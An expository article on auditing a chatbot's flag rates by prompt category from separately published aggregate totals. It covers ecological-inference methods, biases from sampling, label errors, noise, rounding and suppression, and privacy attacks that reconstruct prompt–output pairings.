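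King's basic model assumes that all districts draw their rates from the same distribution, whatever their mix. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that this is Goodman's condition plus an assumption about the distribution's shape. They agree with an earlier critic, Lewis, that King's method makes estimates more efficient if its assumptions hold. It does not correct for rates that change with the mix. In the chatbot's misleading series, the wrong estimate of the medical flag rate is about 4%, well within the possible range, so the bounds would not correct it.

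In 1991, Freedman and colleagues, who later criticized King's method, proposed a very different "neighborhood model", which assumes that all groups in the same place have the same rate, though rates can vary freely between places. For the chatbot, every category would have that day's overall flag rate, and the estimated medical rate would be 5%. This model also fits the totals perfectly, but it can't generally hold at more than one level of aggregation. If it were true of daily totals, it would usually be false of weekly ones.

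Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on North Carolina's voter file, which records the race and party of 5.1 million registered voters. They gave each method only the totals for 2,465 precincts. In the full records, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 percentage points. King's model estimated a gap of 72 points because it put the Democratic share about 12 points too high for Black voters and 6 points too low for White voters. All the methods overestimated the gap, partly because Black voters in mostly Black precincts are more likely to be Democrats than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the fitted line.

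The test also exposed a problem with a widely used model by Rosen and colleagues, which handles more than two outcomes by modeling the counts directly. Its results were similar to those of other methods when Kuriwaki and McCartan merged Libertarians, who make up 0.6% of voters, with a larger group. When they treated Libertarians as a separate outcome, the model's estimate of the share of Democrats among Black voters was wrong by more than 40 points. An auditor with several output labels might have similar trouble if one is rare, such as a flag for one specific danger.

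In another test, the errors went the other way. Kuriwaki and McCartan used anonymous ballot records from 2020 to measure how many people split their tickets, voting for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for the House of Representatives. Each ballot links two choices, much as a matched record links a prompt with its output. In one part of Wisconsin, 16% of Biden voters chose the Republican House candidate, but a line fitted to the precinct totals gave estimates of 9% for Biden voters and an impossible 102% for Trump voters. Across 63 congressional districts, the methods mostly underestimated ticket splitting, because voters in one-sided precincts split their tickets least.

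### Adjusting for what changed

If an auditor knows why flag rates change, a weaker assumption may be enough. In *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025) require only that, among batches alike in other recorded ways, group rates are unrelated to the mix or to batch size. For the chatbot, the recorded factors might include the day of the week, the model version and the filter settings. Among Tuesdays with the same model and filter, each group's expected flag rate should be the same on days with more medical prompts as on days with fewer.

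The simplest way to apply this is to let each category's flag rate depend on the recorded conditions. The auditor fits a regression in which every category share is multiplied by every condition, then uses it to predict the flag rate of an imaginary all-medical batch under each day's conditions. The estimated medical flag rate is the average of these predictions, weighted by the number of medical prompts each day. McCartan and Kuriwaki allow for curved relationships and add a correction from a second model that describes how the mix depends on the conditions. The estimate remains accurate in large samples if either model is correct.

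One simulation generated data from King's own model but made both the group rates and the mix depend on recorded conditions. Adjusting for these conditions mattered much more than the choice of method. The typical error of Goodman's regression fell from 5.4 percentage points to 1.4, and that of King's method from 5.1 to 1.6. A new method proposed in the same study had an error of 1.3 points. Without adjustment, the 95% intervals from Goodman's regression contained the true value only 31% of the time, and those from King's method 22%.

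McCartan and Kuriwaki also tested their method on 1,759 precincts in the Miami area, where voter records show each group's true rate of Republican registration. Goodman's regression overestimated the rate by 9 points for both White and Hispanic voters and gave negative rates for Black and Asian voters. When they adjusted for income, age, past election results and other conditions, the errors were 2 points for White voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters.

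One of the conditions was the share of Hispanic adults with Cuban origins. Where most Hispanic voters are of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic registrants are Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere. Similarly, the recall questions and ordinary medical prompts fall into one category but have different rates. An auditor could adjust for such a difference only if the company published data that tracked it.

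Adjustment helped less elsewhere. In North Carolina, it reduced the error in the estimated gap between Black and White voters by only 6 points, and it made only a modest difference in the ticket-splitting data. Adjusting for more conditions makes the assumption more plausible but leaves less variation in the mix to learn from. In the Wallace example, an analyst might want to compare counties with similar histories of slavery, but those counties also have similar shares of Black voters. If the chatbot's medical share changed only at weekends, an auditor who adjusted for the day of the week would have only chance variation left.

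An auditor can't confirm that the list of conditions is complete, but can calculate how much error a missing one might cause. McCartan and Kuriwaki derive a limit on this error from how much of the remaining variation in outcomes the missing condition explains and how closely it tracks the mix. The auditor can judge plausible values for both by leaving out recorded conditions one at a time. In the Wallace data, which covered several states, leaving out the state could shift the estimated difference between the groups by nearly 100 percentage points. In the North Carolina voter file, leaving out any one condition could shift the estimated difference by less than 10 points, so the conclusion that the groups differ in party registration looks fairly secure.

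### Treating the day as an instrument

Biologists have a similar problem when measuring a cell's proteins destroys the cell, so they have to measure growth in a different one. In *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects*, Schur, Pfister and colleagues (2026) conclude that such data can still show how one quantity affects the other if researchers repeat the measurements under many experimental conditions, which they call environments, and treat the environment as an instrumental variable.

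An instrument is a source of variation that affects an outcome only through the cause of interest. If each drug changes a cell's growth only by changing one protein, researchers can estimate the protein's effect by comparing average growth with average protein level across drugs, even if something unobserved affects both within each cell. Each drug is then an environment, and when all environments have the same number of observations, the standard estimator is a regression of the average outcome on the average cause. For an auditor, each day would be an environment, and the calculation would be the usual line fitted to the daily totals.

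Schur and colleagues require three conditions:

- The prompt and output samples must cover the same environments in the same proportions, with the same average mix of prompts in each.
- The environment must not affect the outcome except through the mix.
- The mix must vary enough, which normally takes at least as many environments as there are effects to estimate.

The last condition can be relaxed if most of the effects are zero. The condition on outcomes is stricter than Goodman's, since it rules out even changes in flag rates that are unrelated to the mix. It would still hold if a news story brought in more medical questions of the usual kind, but not if the model were updated or a new filter were added.

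With few observations in each environment, the standard estimator is biased toward zero. Suppose the company counted medical prompts in one random sample of 1,000 conversations each day and flags in a separate sample of the same size. Chance variation in the two samples would be unrelated, so it would add nothing to the covariance, but it would inflate the variance of the medical total. The expected slope would be 0.036 instead of 0.167. With 3,600 conversations in each sample, the expected slope would be half the true value, and with a million, the bias would almost disappear.

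To remove this bias, Schur and colleagues developed an estimator called Splitup, which divides each environment's sample in two and multiplies the averages of the two halves. Chance errors in the halves are independent, so they cancel out over many environments and leave only the variation due to drift. Averaging over all possible splits gives a formula that requires no actual splitting. For yes-or-no labels, it amounts to subtracting the expected chance variance, p(1 − p)/M, from the variance of the daily shares. With 1,000 conversations a day, this reduces the variance from 0.000115 to 0.000025 and returns the slope to 0.167. An auditor should not make this correction when both totals come from the same conversations, because chance then contributes to the covariance as well, and the corrected slope would be about 0.77.

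The instrument is also used to estimate a slightly different quantity from the one the auditor wants. The auditor wants the actual medical flag rate, even if it is high partly because medical users mostly had an older model that drew more flags on everything. The method of Schur and colleagues instead aims to estimate how flags would change if more prompts were medical and nothing else changed.

*Outstrumental Variable Regression* (Schur, Kühne and colleagues, 2026) estimates a causal effect using environments that change how the outcome arises, as a model update might, but leave the effect itself the same. An ordinary instrument rules out such changes. The method first estimates the average outcome for each value of the cause in every environment. It then subtracts one environment's results from the others', which cancels the constant effect and leaves information about the hidden influences.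 Finally, it estimates the effect while adjusting for these differences. The differences must capture all of the bias from hidden influences, and the cause must still vary after the adjustment.

The first step requires matched records, which an auditor with separate totals doesn't have. Even with those records, the method would not work for a yes-or-no category, such as whether a prompt is medical. If the differences between environments were the same for both kinds of prompt, they could not correct any bias, and if not, they would reveal which kind each prompt was, so no variation would remain after the adjustment. The method might suit a measured attribute, such as prompt length, but an auditor with matched records could calculate the flag rate for each category directly.

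## What if the two statistics do not describe the same independent records exactly?

The batch method can fail even when the mix of prompts and the flag rates stay constant. The calculations assume that both totals cover the same records, that the records are independent, that the labels are correct, and that the company publishes an exact count for every batch. A company may have good reasons to depart from any of these conditions. Some departures hide a real association between medical prompts and flags, while others exaggerate it or create a false one.

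### Separate samples of prompts and outputs

Classifying every conversation costs money, so a company may classify only a sample. Suppose the invented chatbot has a million conversations a day. The company classifies the prompts in a random 1% of them and the outputs in another random 1%, chosen independently. Each sample contains 10,000 conversations, but only about 100 are in both.

Without drift, the totals vary together only because some prompts and outputs belong to the same record. If both samples contained the same 10,000 conversations, the covariance would be 10,000 × 0.015 = 150. If they had only 100 conversations in common, it would be 1.5. The standard deviations of the totals would stay the same, so the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.0023. An auditor would need about 730,000 batches, or 2,000 years of daily totals, to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing that correlation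 from zero at the 5% significance level.

The error biases the audit toward finding no difference between categories. An auditor who didn't know about the sampling would, on average, estimate a medical flag rate of 5.15%, almost exactly the overall rate. If half the records in each sample were also in the other, the estimate would be 12.5%.

Real samples can be far smaller than 1%. Chatterji and colleagues sampled an average of about 2,700 ChatGPT messages a day while daily traffic grew to 2.6 billion messages. If two independent samples of that size were drawn each day from 2.6 billion messages, they would have a message in common about once a year.

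Separate sampling weakens the correlation from drift much less, because any random sample tends to contain more medical prompts on a day when there are more of them. If the medical share varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and the flag rates stay fixed, the statistics from the two samples of 10,000 have a correlation of 0.31, and about 80 days of data give an 80% chance of detecting it. The fitted slope is 0.12 instead of 0.167, but the Splitup correction from the previous section restores it to 0.167.

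Samples can also leave out different people. Chatterji and colleagues had exact message totals for all consumer plans, but their categories came from a sample that excluded logged-out users, deleted conversations, banned accounts, and people who gave their age as under 18 or had opted out of model training. Suppose the chatbot's prompt totals omit banned accounts, but its flag totals include 10 flags a day from them. If these extra flags are unrelated to the day's medical prompts, the covariance is still 15. But the auditor sees 60 flags per 1,000 prompts and estimates flag rates of 21% for medical prompts and 4.3% for others. Both rates are one percentage point too high, but the difference between them is still correct.

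### Several messages from the same user

If a company counts messages instead of conversations, one user may contribute many records to a batch. A user who asks one medical question is more likely to ask another, so the category of one message can be related to the flag on a different one. With k messages from each user, the covariance becomes

cov(X, Y) = M × [(r − pq) + (k − 1) × c],

where c is the covariance between one message's category and the flag on another message from the same user. With 1,000 messages, ten per user, and c = 0.003, the covariance is 15 + 27 = 42. The covariance method would put the medical flag rate at 47% instead of 20%.

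Ordinary differences between users could make c 0.003. This would happen if users had the same flag rates within each category but the share of their questions about medicine varied with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The fitted line would still give the right answer, because the variance of the medical total would rise from 90 to 252, making the slope 42/252, or 0.167. The line would give the wrong answer if people who ask many medical questions also draw more flags on everything else. If that doubled c to 0.006, the slope would be 0.27 and the estimated medical flag rate about 30%.

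Heavy users make the error worse, because a person with 55 messages contributes far more pairs of messages than 11 people with five each. If 90 of the chatbot's users sent five messages and ten sent 55, the average would still be ten, but the covariance method would estimate a medical flag rate of 115%. Real chatbot use is very uneven. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers for *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*. The mean number of conversations per volunteer was 162, and the median was 60.

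Longer batches also collect more messages from each person. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If each batch contained 26 messages per user and c were still 0.003, the estimate for the chatbot would be 95%.

Users who return on later days also make the batches dependent, so ordinary standard errors can be too small. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella faced a similar problem and estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole users instead of single conversations. An auditor with only totals can't do that, but could resample blocks of consecutive days.

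A small random sample of messages largely avoids this problem, because it rarely includes two from the same person. It also reduces precision only slightly, since precision depends much more on the number of batches than on their size. But the company has to count prompts and outputs in the same sample, or almost no records will be in both totals.

The totals must also count the same kind of unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Converting a share of users into a share of messages requires knowing how many such messages each user sends.

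### Errors in the labels

Suppose the chatbot's prompt classifier recognizes 80% of medical prompts and mistakes 2% of the others for medical ones. It classifies 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its errors still bias later estimates, which *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns can happen even when accuracy is above 90%.

If the errors are unrelated to the flags, they multiply the covariance by

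sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.80 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.78.

Sensitivity is the share of medical prompts that the classifier labels as medical, and specificity is the share of other prompts that it labels as non-medical. The covariance falls from 15 to 11.7, and the estimated medical flag rate falls from 20% to 17%. An analyst with matched records would also get 17%, because that is the flag rate among the prompts the classifier labels as medical.

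In large batches with drift, however, the same errors make the slope steeper. When the true medical share rises by one percentage point, the measured share rises by only 0.78 points, but the flag rate still rises by the full 0.167 points. The fitted slope is therefore 0.167/0.78, or 0.21, and the estimated medical flag rate is about 24%. With the drift described above, the two effects cancel at about 4,200 conversations a day, so errors in the prompt labels shrink the estimated difference in smaller batches and enlarge it in larger ones.

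Epidemiologists see the same reversal when they compare disease rates across regions. Webster (2007), in *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, gives an example in which exposure to a hazard raises a person's risk from 10% to 80%, a difference of 70 points. In one group 20% of members are exposed, and in another 90% are. If researchers misclassify 20% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people, the difference in the pooled individual records shrinks to 42 points, but a line through the two group averages gives 117 points, more than the possible maximum of 100. Webster's result requires the error rates to be the same in every group, and he notes that random error in a measured quantity, as opposed to a yes-or-no label, flattens the line even for groups. Such error also flattens the line in individual records. In a simulation in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for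 Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), random annotation error reduced a slope from 0.49 to 0.29.

Errors in the flags flatten the slope at every batch size. These errors matter if an auditor wants to know how often outputs broke the company's policy, not just how often the filter flagged them. If the filter catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, the slope shrinks to 79% of its true value.

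### How accurate are the classifiers?

Researchers often measure agreement between a classifier and people with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifiers with human labels on 149 messages from WildChat. Kappa was 0.83 for whether a message was about work and 0.56 for its topic. It was only 0.14 for whether the user seemed satisfied, which is the closest of their labels to an output flag. People also agreed poorly with each other on that question, with an average kappa of 0.20.

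A classifier can do worse on new data. Chatterji and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.74 for sorting messages into asking, doing and expressing. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same three categories to whole conversations, kappa was 0.55. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that a person had labeled "expressing", but only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there, so it made the category look more than twice as common as it was. Kappa ranged from 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.72 in Brazil, but each country had only about 50 labeled conversations, so some of that difference may be chance. If accuracy does differ between countries, the error rates will vary from batch to batch as the mix of countries changes.

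Labels for what the chatbot did are no more reliable. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a language model to label whether WildChat conversations had completed the user's task. The model agreed with one annotator on 52% of the test conversations and with the other on 39%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 62%. The test set overrepresented some labels, and estimated agreement for the whole dataset is higher, at 72% and 81%.

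Safety classifiers can do very well on one kind of text and badly on another. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier finds most harmful requests and raises few false alarms. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 99 out of 100 on HarmBench, a set of requests written to test safeguards, but 54 on ToxicChat, which consists of requests from real users. The newer Llama Guard 4 scored 51 on ToxicChat. These scores are for requests, so they don't directly measure how well a classifier judges outputs.

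False alarms are a particular problem for rare categories. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some of them to detect enough of the conversations that matter, and that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the figures it reports. Suppose 0.05% of prompts are dangerous, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of these and mislabels 0.1% of the rest as dangerous. More than two-thirds of the prompts it labels dangerous will be false alarms. If the true flag rates are 50% for dangerous prompts and 5% for others, the prompts labeled dangerous will have a flag rate of only 19%.

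### When prompt and output errors are linked

If one classifier labels both prompts and outputs, it may make related mistakes on both. Suppose 100 of the chatbot's 1,000 prompts are medical, 50 outputs violate policy, and 5 records have both a medical prompt and a violating output. The true violation rate is then 5% for medical prompts and 5% for others. Now suppose ten of the records with neither property are crime stories that mention overdoses, and the classifier wrongly labels their prompts as medical and their outputs as violations. The totals rise to 110 medical prompts and 60 violations, and 15 records have both labels. The apparent violation rate becomes 13.6% for medical prompts and 5.1% for others.

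Matched records would show the same false difference because the mistakes are in the labels. A longer series would only make the auditor more confident that medical prompts are riskier.

Researchers already use one model to label both sides of a conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used one to code the behavior of both users and chatbots, with a kappa of 0.57 against the researchers' own labels. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate Claude conversations on traits of the user, such as vulnerability and dependence, and on whether the interaction could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations that scored higher on the user traits also tended to score higher on the risk of distortion. The relationship may be real, and over 95% of the ratings in a validation set fell within one severity level of a human rating.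 But that check doesn't show whether the model tends to misjudge the user's traits and the risk of distortion in the same conversations.

Separate classifiers can still make related errors. A filter might wrongly flag an extra 1.8% of medical outputs because they contain drug names, and miss violations in 0.2% of other outputs. Because medical prompts are a ninth as common as the rest, the extra and missing flags cancel and the total remains 50, but the difference between the two flag rates rises by 2 percentage points. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a similar case, in which labeling errors average zero but still shift a slope because they depend on the group.

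*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that language models make different mistakes, so the choice of model can change the size and even the direction of the bias. A company that replaces its classifier partway through a series may therefore change the measured association even if the chatbot stays the same.

A company can test for linked errors by having people label a sample and comparing the classifier's error rates across groups. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports such a comparison from a field experiment with two chatbot personas. The classifier's labels for users' intentions differed from human judges' labels in 16.3% of sessions with one persona and 16.0% with the other. For the chatbot, the company would compare the filter's rates of missed violations and false alarms on medical prompts with its rates on other prompts.

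### Noise added to the totals

To protect users, a company may add random noise to each total before publishing it. A common choice is Laplace noise, which is symmetric around zero and has a variance of twice its scale squared. If the company adds noise independently to the two totals, it doesn't bias the covariance. But noise in the medical total increases that total's variance, which flattens the fitted line. For batches of 1,000 with no drift:

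| Scale of the noise | Expected covariance | Expected slope | Batches needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0.167 | 365 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.163 | 388 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.052 | 5,840 |

Noise reduces the slope by 2% at scale 1 and by 69% at scale 10. The last column is for the covariance method, which stays unbiased but needs 16 times as many batches at scale 10.

*Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) examines the same effect in ordinary regression. Noise in the outcome alone leaves the slope unbiased, but noise in both variables flattens it, and the usual confidence intervals contain the true value less often as the noise grows. If the company publishes the noise scale, an auditor can subtract the noise variance from the variance of the medical total. At scale 10, the corrected variance is 290 − 200 = 90, which brings the slope back to 0.167. *Differential Privacy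 for Network Connectedness Indices* (2026) shows that with this kind of correction, the estimated slope approaches the true slope as the data grow.

Larger batches do help here. With a million conversations a day, the medical total has a chance variance of 90,000, so an extra 200 makes almost no difference.

But the noise in the two totals has to be independent. If a company added noise to each of the four inner cells and then published their row and column sums, the noise in the medical-and-flagged cell would enter both totals and increase their covariance. The estimated medical flag rate would be 22% at a noise scale of 1 and 220% at a scale of 10.

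A company could also randomize individual labels before counting them. *AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes doing this for common categories in chatbot logs and hiding rare ones, which would leave no usable totals for the rare categories. Its small simulation flips each bit with 25% probability and treats any category below 1% as rare. If the company flipped both labels on each record independently with that probability, the covariance would shrink to a quarter of its true value. An auditor who knew the probability could correct for this, but would need about 150 times as many batches for the same precision.

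### Rounding

*Causal Inference with Corrupted Data* (2021) treats rounding as a form of data corruption, along with measurement error and privacy noise. Fine rounding behaves much like a little extra noise, but coarse rounding can remove most of the variation that the batch method needs.

With a million conversations a day, rounding shares to the nearest 0.1 percentage point means rounding the totals to the nearest 1,000 records, but the medical total has a chance standard deviation of only 300. If the true shares are exactly 10% and 5%, the published medical share will be 10.0% on about 90% of days, and the flagged share will be 5.0% on about 98%. The rounding reduces the covariance between the totals from 15,000 to about 2,800, which lowers the estimated medical flag rate from 20% to about 8%. With 1,000 conversations a day, the same rounding changes nothing, because one record is 0.1%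 of the total.

Rounding again affects the slope less when the medical share drifts. If the share varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, it moves across several rounding steps, and the slope in batches of a million stays close to 0.167. The slope's standard error after a year rises from 0.002 to about 0.004.

OpenAI rounded its estimates for sensitive conversations to 0.01 percentage points, which is 1.8 million messages at a volume of 18 billion a week. If 0.05% of messages fell into a category and the messages were independent, the weekly count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of only 3,000. Rounding would hide practically all of that variation in a published series.

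### Missing batches

Companies often withhold small counts. If they do this with the flag total, the published days are no longer a fair sample. Suppose four kinds of day are equally common:

| Medical prompts | Flags | Published if the minimum is 45 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 41 | No |
| 88 | 55 | Yes |
| 112 | 45 | Yes |
| 112 | 59 | Yes |

Across all four days, those with 88 medical prompts average 48 flags and those with 112 average 52, so the slope is 4/24, or 0.167. Among the published days, the averages are 55 and 52, so the slope is −0.125. The sign changes because the rule removes a low-flag day with 88 medical prompts but keeps the corresponding day with 112.

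In a long series of ordinary days, a minimum of 45 flags would remove about a fifth of the batches and reduce the slope to about 0.10. That error would be hard to notice because 0.10 is a plausible value.

Replacing withheld counts with zeros can cause a much larger error in the other direction. Chatterji and colleagues set cells below their 100-user threshold to zero in some charts. If the chatbot's company recorded the 41 flags in the first row as zero, and an auditor treated that zero as a real count, the slope would be about 1.02, which would mean that every additional medical prompt produced a flag.

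Withholding days with few medical prompts is less harmful. It reduces the covariance but doesn't bias the slope if the flag rates are fixed, because the selection depends only on the prompts. Selecting by batch size can also be harmless. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella excluded months with fewer than 20 conversations from their trends, which would bias a slope only if flag rates differed in quiet months.

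A company might instead publish figures only on notable days. Suppose each day has either 90 or 110 medical prompts and either 43 or 57 flags, and all four combinations are equally common, so the two totals are unrelated. If the company reports only days when at least one total is high, it leaves out the days with 90 medical prompts and 43 flags. Every published day with 90 medical prompts then has 57 flags, while those with 110 average 50. The slope of flags on medical prompts is −0.35, even though medical prompts have no effect on flags.

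## Does separating prompts from outputs protect users?

Companies publish separate totals for prompts and outputs largely to stop outsiders from learning whose medical question led to a flagged answer. This works fairly well in a batch of 1,000 conversations, provided that nothing else in the release links prompts to outputs. But anyone who has learned the joint distribution of prompts and outputs from many batches can guess individual pairs, and in small batches those guesses can be very accurate.

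### How a release can reveal the pairs

Pairing leakage is information beyond the batch totals about which output belongs to which prompt. It can come from timestamps or from lists that the company forgot to shuffle. The invented chatbot answers one prompt every 86 seconds on average, so a prompt and an output recorded five seconds apart almost certainly belong together. At a million conversations a day, about a dozen would fall in the same second, and an outsider would need more detail to tell them apart.

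Additional attributes can provide enough detail to match prompts with their outputs. Suppose each row also has ten yes-or-no attributes that a prompt shares with its output, such as whether the text is in English or contains code. If each attribute splits the 1,000 records evenly and independently, about 38% of them have a unique combination, so an outsider can match them exactly. With 20 attributes, that share rises to about 99.9%.

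Totals can also reveal which output came from which prompt when the batch is very small. If a company breaks both totals down by language on a day when only one person sent a prompt in Icelandic, the two Icelandic rows together are a matched record of that person's prompt and its output.

A larger batch offers no protection if every output in it has a flag, because anyone known to be in the batch must have received one. *ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues) pointed out this kind of weakness in k-anonymity, a rule that makes each published record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. Hiding a patient among nine others doesn't help if all ten have the same disease. Totals can also show outsiders that nobody in a batch received a flag. If the chatbot's company published hourly totals, with about 42 conversations each, about 12% of hours would have no flags.

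Outsiders can sometimes create a small batch by subtraction. Suppose the company publishes totals of 1,000 conversations, 100 medical prompts and 50 flags, then corrects them to 999, 99 and 49 after a user deletes her account. Both sets of totals would pass any reasonable minimum group size, but the difference between them is one conversation with a medical prompt and a flagged output. *Research highlights*, a blog post by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, describes a more elaborate version of this attack by Keyes and Flaxman. They showed that someone could reconstruct records from successive population statistics and identify transgender people by looking for changes in declared gender.

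Minimum group sizes also fail if an attacker controls most of the group. Someone who plants 99 conversations in a group of 100 can subtract them and see the remaining one. *CLIOPATRA* uses planted conversations to attack the written summaries of a Clio-type system. When the attacker knew one of the target's symptoms, a simple version of the attack recovered the target's disease in 34% to 71% of cases, depending on which language model wrote the summaries. An attacker who relied on general medical knowledge and never saw the summaries succeeded at about half the highest rate.

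Pairing leakage breaks the company's promise to its users, and it can also mislead an auditor whose method assumes that all pairings are equally likely. Calculations from whole-batch totals are safe, because order doesn't affect a sum. But suppose an auditor downloads only the first 100 rows of each list, believing that the company shuffled both. If it had, only ten of those prompts, on average, would have their outputs in the download, so the auditor divides the covariance by ten. If the company kept the original order, all 100 pairs are there, and the estimated medical flag rate is 155%.

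### Guessing a pair without leakage

Suppose a batch of two conversations has one medical prompt and one flagged output, and nothing in the release reveals which prompt produced which output. A reader who knows nothing about how prompt topics and flags are related has no reason to favor either pairing, so they would put the chance that the medical prompt produced the flagged output at 50%.

An auditor who has studied many other batches can infer more about which prompt the flag belongs to. The earlier likelihood calculation for a batch like this one gave a probability of 2 × 0.02 × 0.87 = 0.0348 for the case where the flag belongs to the medical prompt, and 2 × 0.08 × 0.03 = 0.0048 for the case where it belongs to the other prompt. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the flag belongs to the medical prompt is 0.0348 / (0.0348 + 0.0048), or 88%.

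The auditor can make this guess without a precise estimate. After a year of daily totals, a typical 95% interval for the medical flag rate ran from about 13% to 27%. Using those two values instead of 20% gives 78% and 93%.

The guess gets worse as the batch grows. In the batch of two, the flag is 7.25 times as likely to belong to the medical prompt as to the other one, so in a batch of M conversations with one medical prompt and one flag, the chance that they belong together is 7.25 / (7.25 + M − 1):

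| Conversations in the batch | All pairings equally likely | Joint distribution known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 10 | 10% | 45% |
| 42 | 2.4% | 15% |
| 100 | 1% | 6.8% |

On an ordinary day, with 100 medical prompts and 50 flags, someone who knows the joint distribution would give each medical user a 20% chance of having received a flag. Even on a day with 57 flags, the chance rises only to about 22%. An outsider therefore learns most of what they can about a user from the general pattern, and very little from the totals for the batch that contains the user's conversation.

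The joint distribution also lets people infer something about a prompt from its output. Of the 50 flagged outputs, 20 answered medical prompts, so someone who sees a safety notice on a colleague's screen can infer a 40% chance that the question was medical. Without the joint distribution, they would estimate 10%. Such an inference could do real harm if the category were suicide.

### Anatomy and the deFinetti attack

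Database researchers proposed a very similar separation in *Anatomy* (Xiao and Tao, 2006), which publishes a dataset as two tables. One contains traits that might identify a person, such as age, gender and zip code, and the other contains sensitive values, such as diseases. Both tables show which group each entry belongs to, but neither shows which person has which disease. The groups correspond to batches, the traits to prompt categories and the diseases to output flags.

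Kifer (2009), in *Attacks on Privacy and deFinetti's Theorem*, gives an example with groups of four people. The second table lists AIDS, cancer, flu and no disease for a 25-year-old man's group. Because all four values are different, each was supposed to have a 25% chance of being his.

That figure assumes that every pairing is equally likely. Privacy researchers call this the random worlds model, and Kifer objects that anyone who reasons this way can't learn from the data. He imagines a table of 200 people in which 100 nonsmokers don't have lung cancer and 99 smokers do. The last person smokes, but the table doesn't show whether he has cancer. Under random worlds, both possible tables are equally likely, so his chance of cancer is 50%, the same as before anyone saw the other 199 records. If the reader instead starts out not knowing how smoking and cancer are related, and considers all joint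 distributions equally plausible, the chance is 100/101, or about 99%.

The attack is named after a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. The theorem applies to an endless sequence of records whose order carries no information. It shows that a reader's beliefs about such records are mathematically the same as if someone had picked a distribution at random and then drawn each record independently from it. Since the reader doesn't know which distribution was picked, every record gives some information about all the others. For example, if someone picks one of two trick coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, the first flip reveals all the later ones.

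Kifer shows what this means for separated tables with 12 patients in groups of two:

| Group | Smokers | Diseases listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Cancer, flu |
| 2 | Neither | Flu, none |
| 3 | One | Cancer, none |
| 4 | Both | Cancer, none |
| 5 | Neither | Flu, none |
| 6 | One | Cancer, none |

Every group with a smoker includes someone with cancer, and no group without a smoker does. Under the random worlds assumption, the nonsmoker in group 6 has a 50% chance of having cancer. Kifer calculates about 16%, because the other groups suggest that the smoker is the one with cancer.

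With thousands of records, adding up every possible pairing is impractical, as it was for the exact likelihood of a batch. Kifer's program samples pairings instead:

1. It shuffles the sensitive values within each group and temporarily treats the result as correct.
2. It counts how often each trait occurs with each sensitive value and uses the counts to draw a plausible joint distribution at random.
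3. It proposes a new shuffle for each group. It accepts the new shuffle if that makes the group's records more probable. Otherwise it accepts it only some of the time, and less often the less probable the records become.
4. It repeats the second and third steps many times, discards the first half of the results, and counts how often the rest give a person each sensitive value.

He tested it on 30,162 people from the Adult dataset, with occupation as the sensitive value. The program knew each person's type of employer, family relationship, gender and whether they earned more than $50,000. There were 14 occupations, and Kifer measured how often the program's top choice was correct for 1,000 randomly selected people:

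| People per group | Random worlds | deFinetti attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 57.6% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 40.6% |

The program had no matched records and no information about how occupation relates to the other traits. Its predictions were overconfident. In groups of four, it assigned a probability of at least 80% to one occupation for about 11% of people, but that occupation was correct for only 67% of them. Kifer attributes the overconfidence to the program's simplified model, which treats a person's traits as unrelated once the occupation is known.

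Larger groups weaken the attack because each has more possible pairings and there are fewer groups to learn from. Cormode extended Kifer's experiment in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) and found that accuracy fell below 30% in groups of seven, where a random guess within the group is right 14% of the time. When he merged groups in threes, the attack did little better than the 1-in-7 guarantee.

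A company could also weaken the correlation itself. *Efficient Sanitization of Unsafe Data Correlations* (AL Bouna, Clifton and Malluhi, 2015) gives an example of 15 prescriptions in groups of three, from which a reader can learn that American patients tend to receive one particular drug. Its method deletes the country from three of the nine American records so that no drug is too strongly linked to the United States. Doing the same to a chatbot's data would hide part of the relationship that the auditor wants to measure.

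### Is learning a true pattern a breach of privacy?

The 88% guess about the two-conversation batch comes from two steps. Learning how often medical prompts draw flags raises the estimated chance of a flag from 5% to 20% for every medical user, even those whose conversations never appeared in the data. Seeing the totals for the user's own batch then raises it from 20% to 88%, which is possible only because the user's conversation is in that batch. Researchers broadly agree that the second step is a privacy problem, but disagree about whether the first is.

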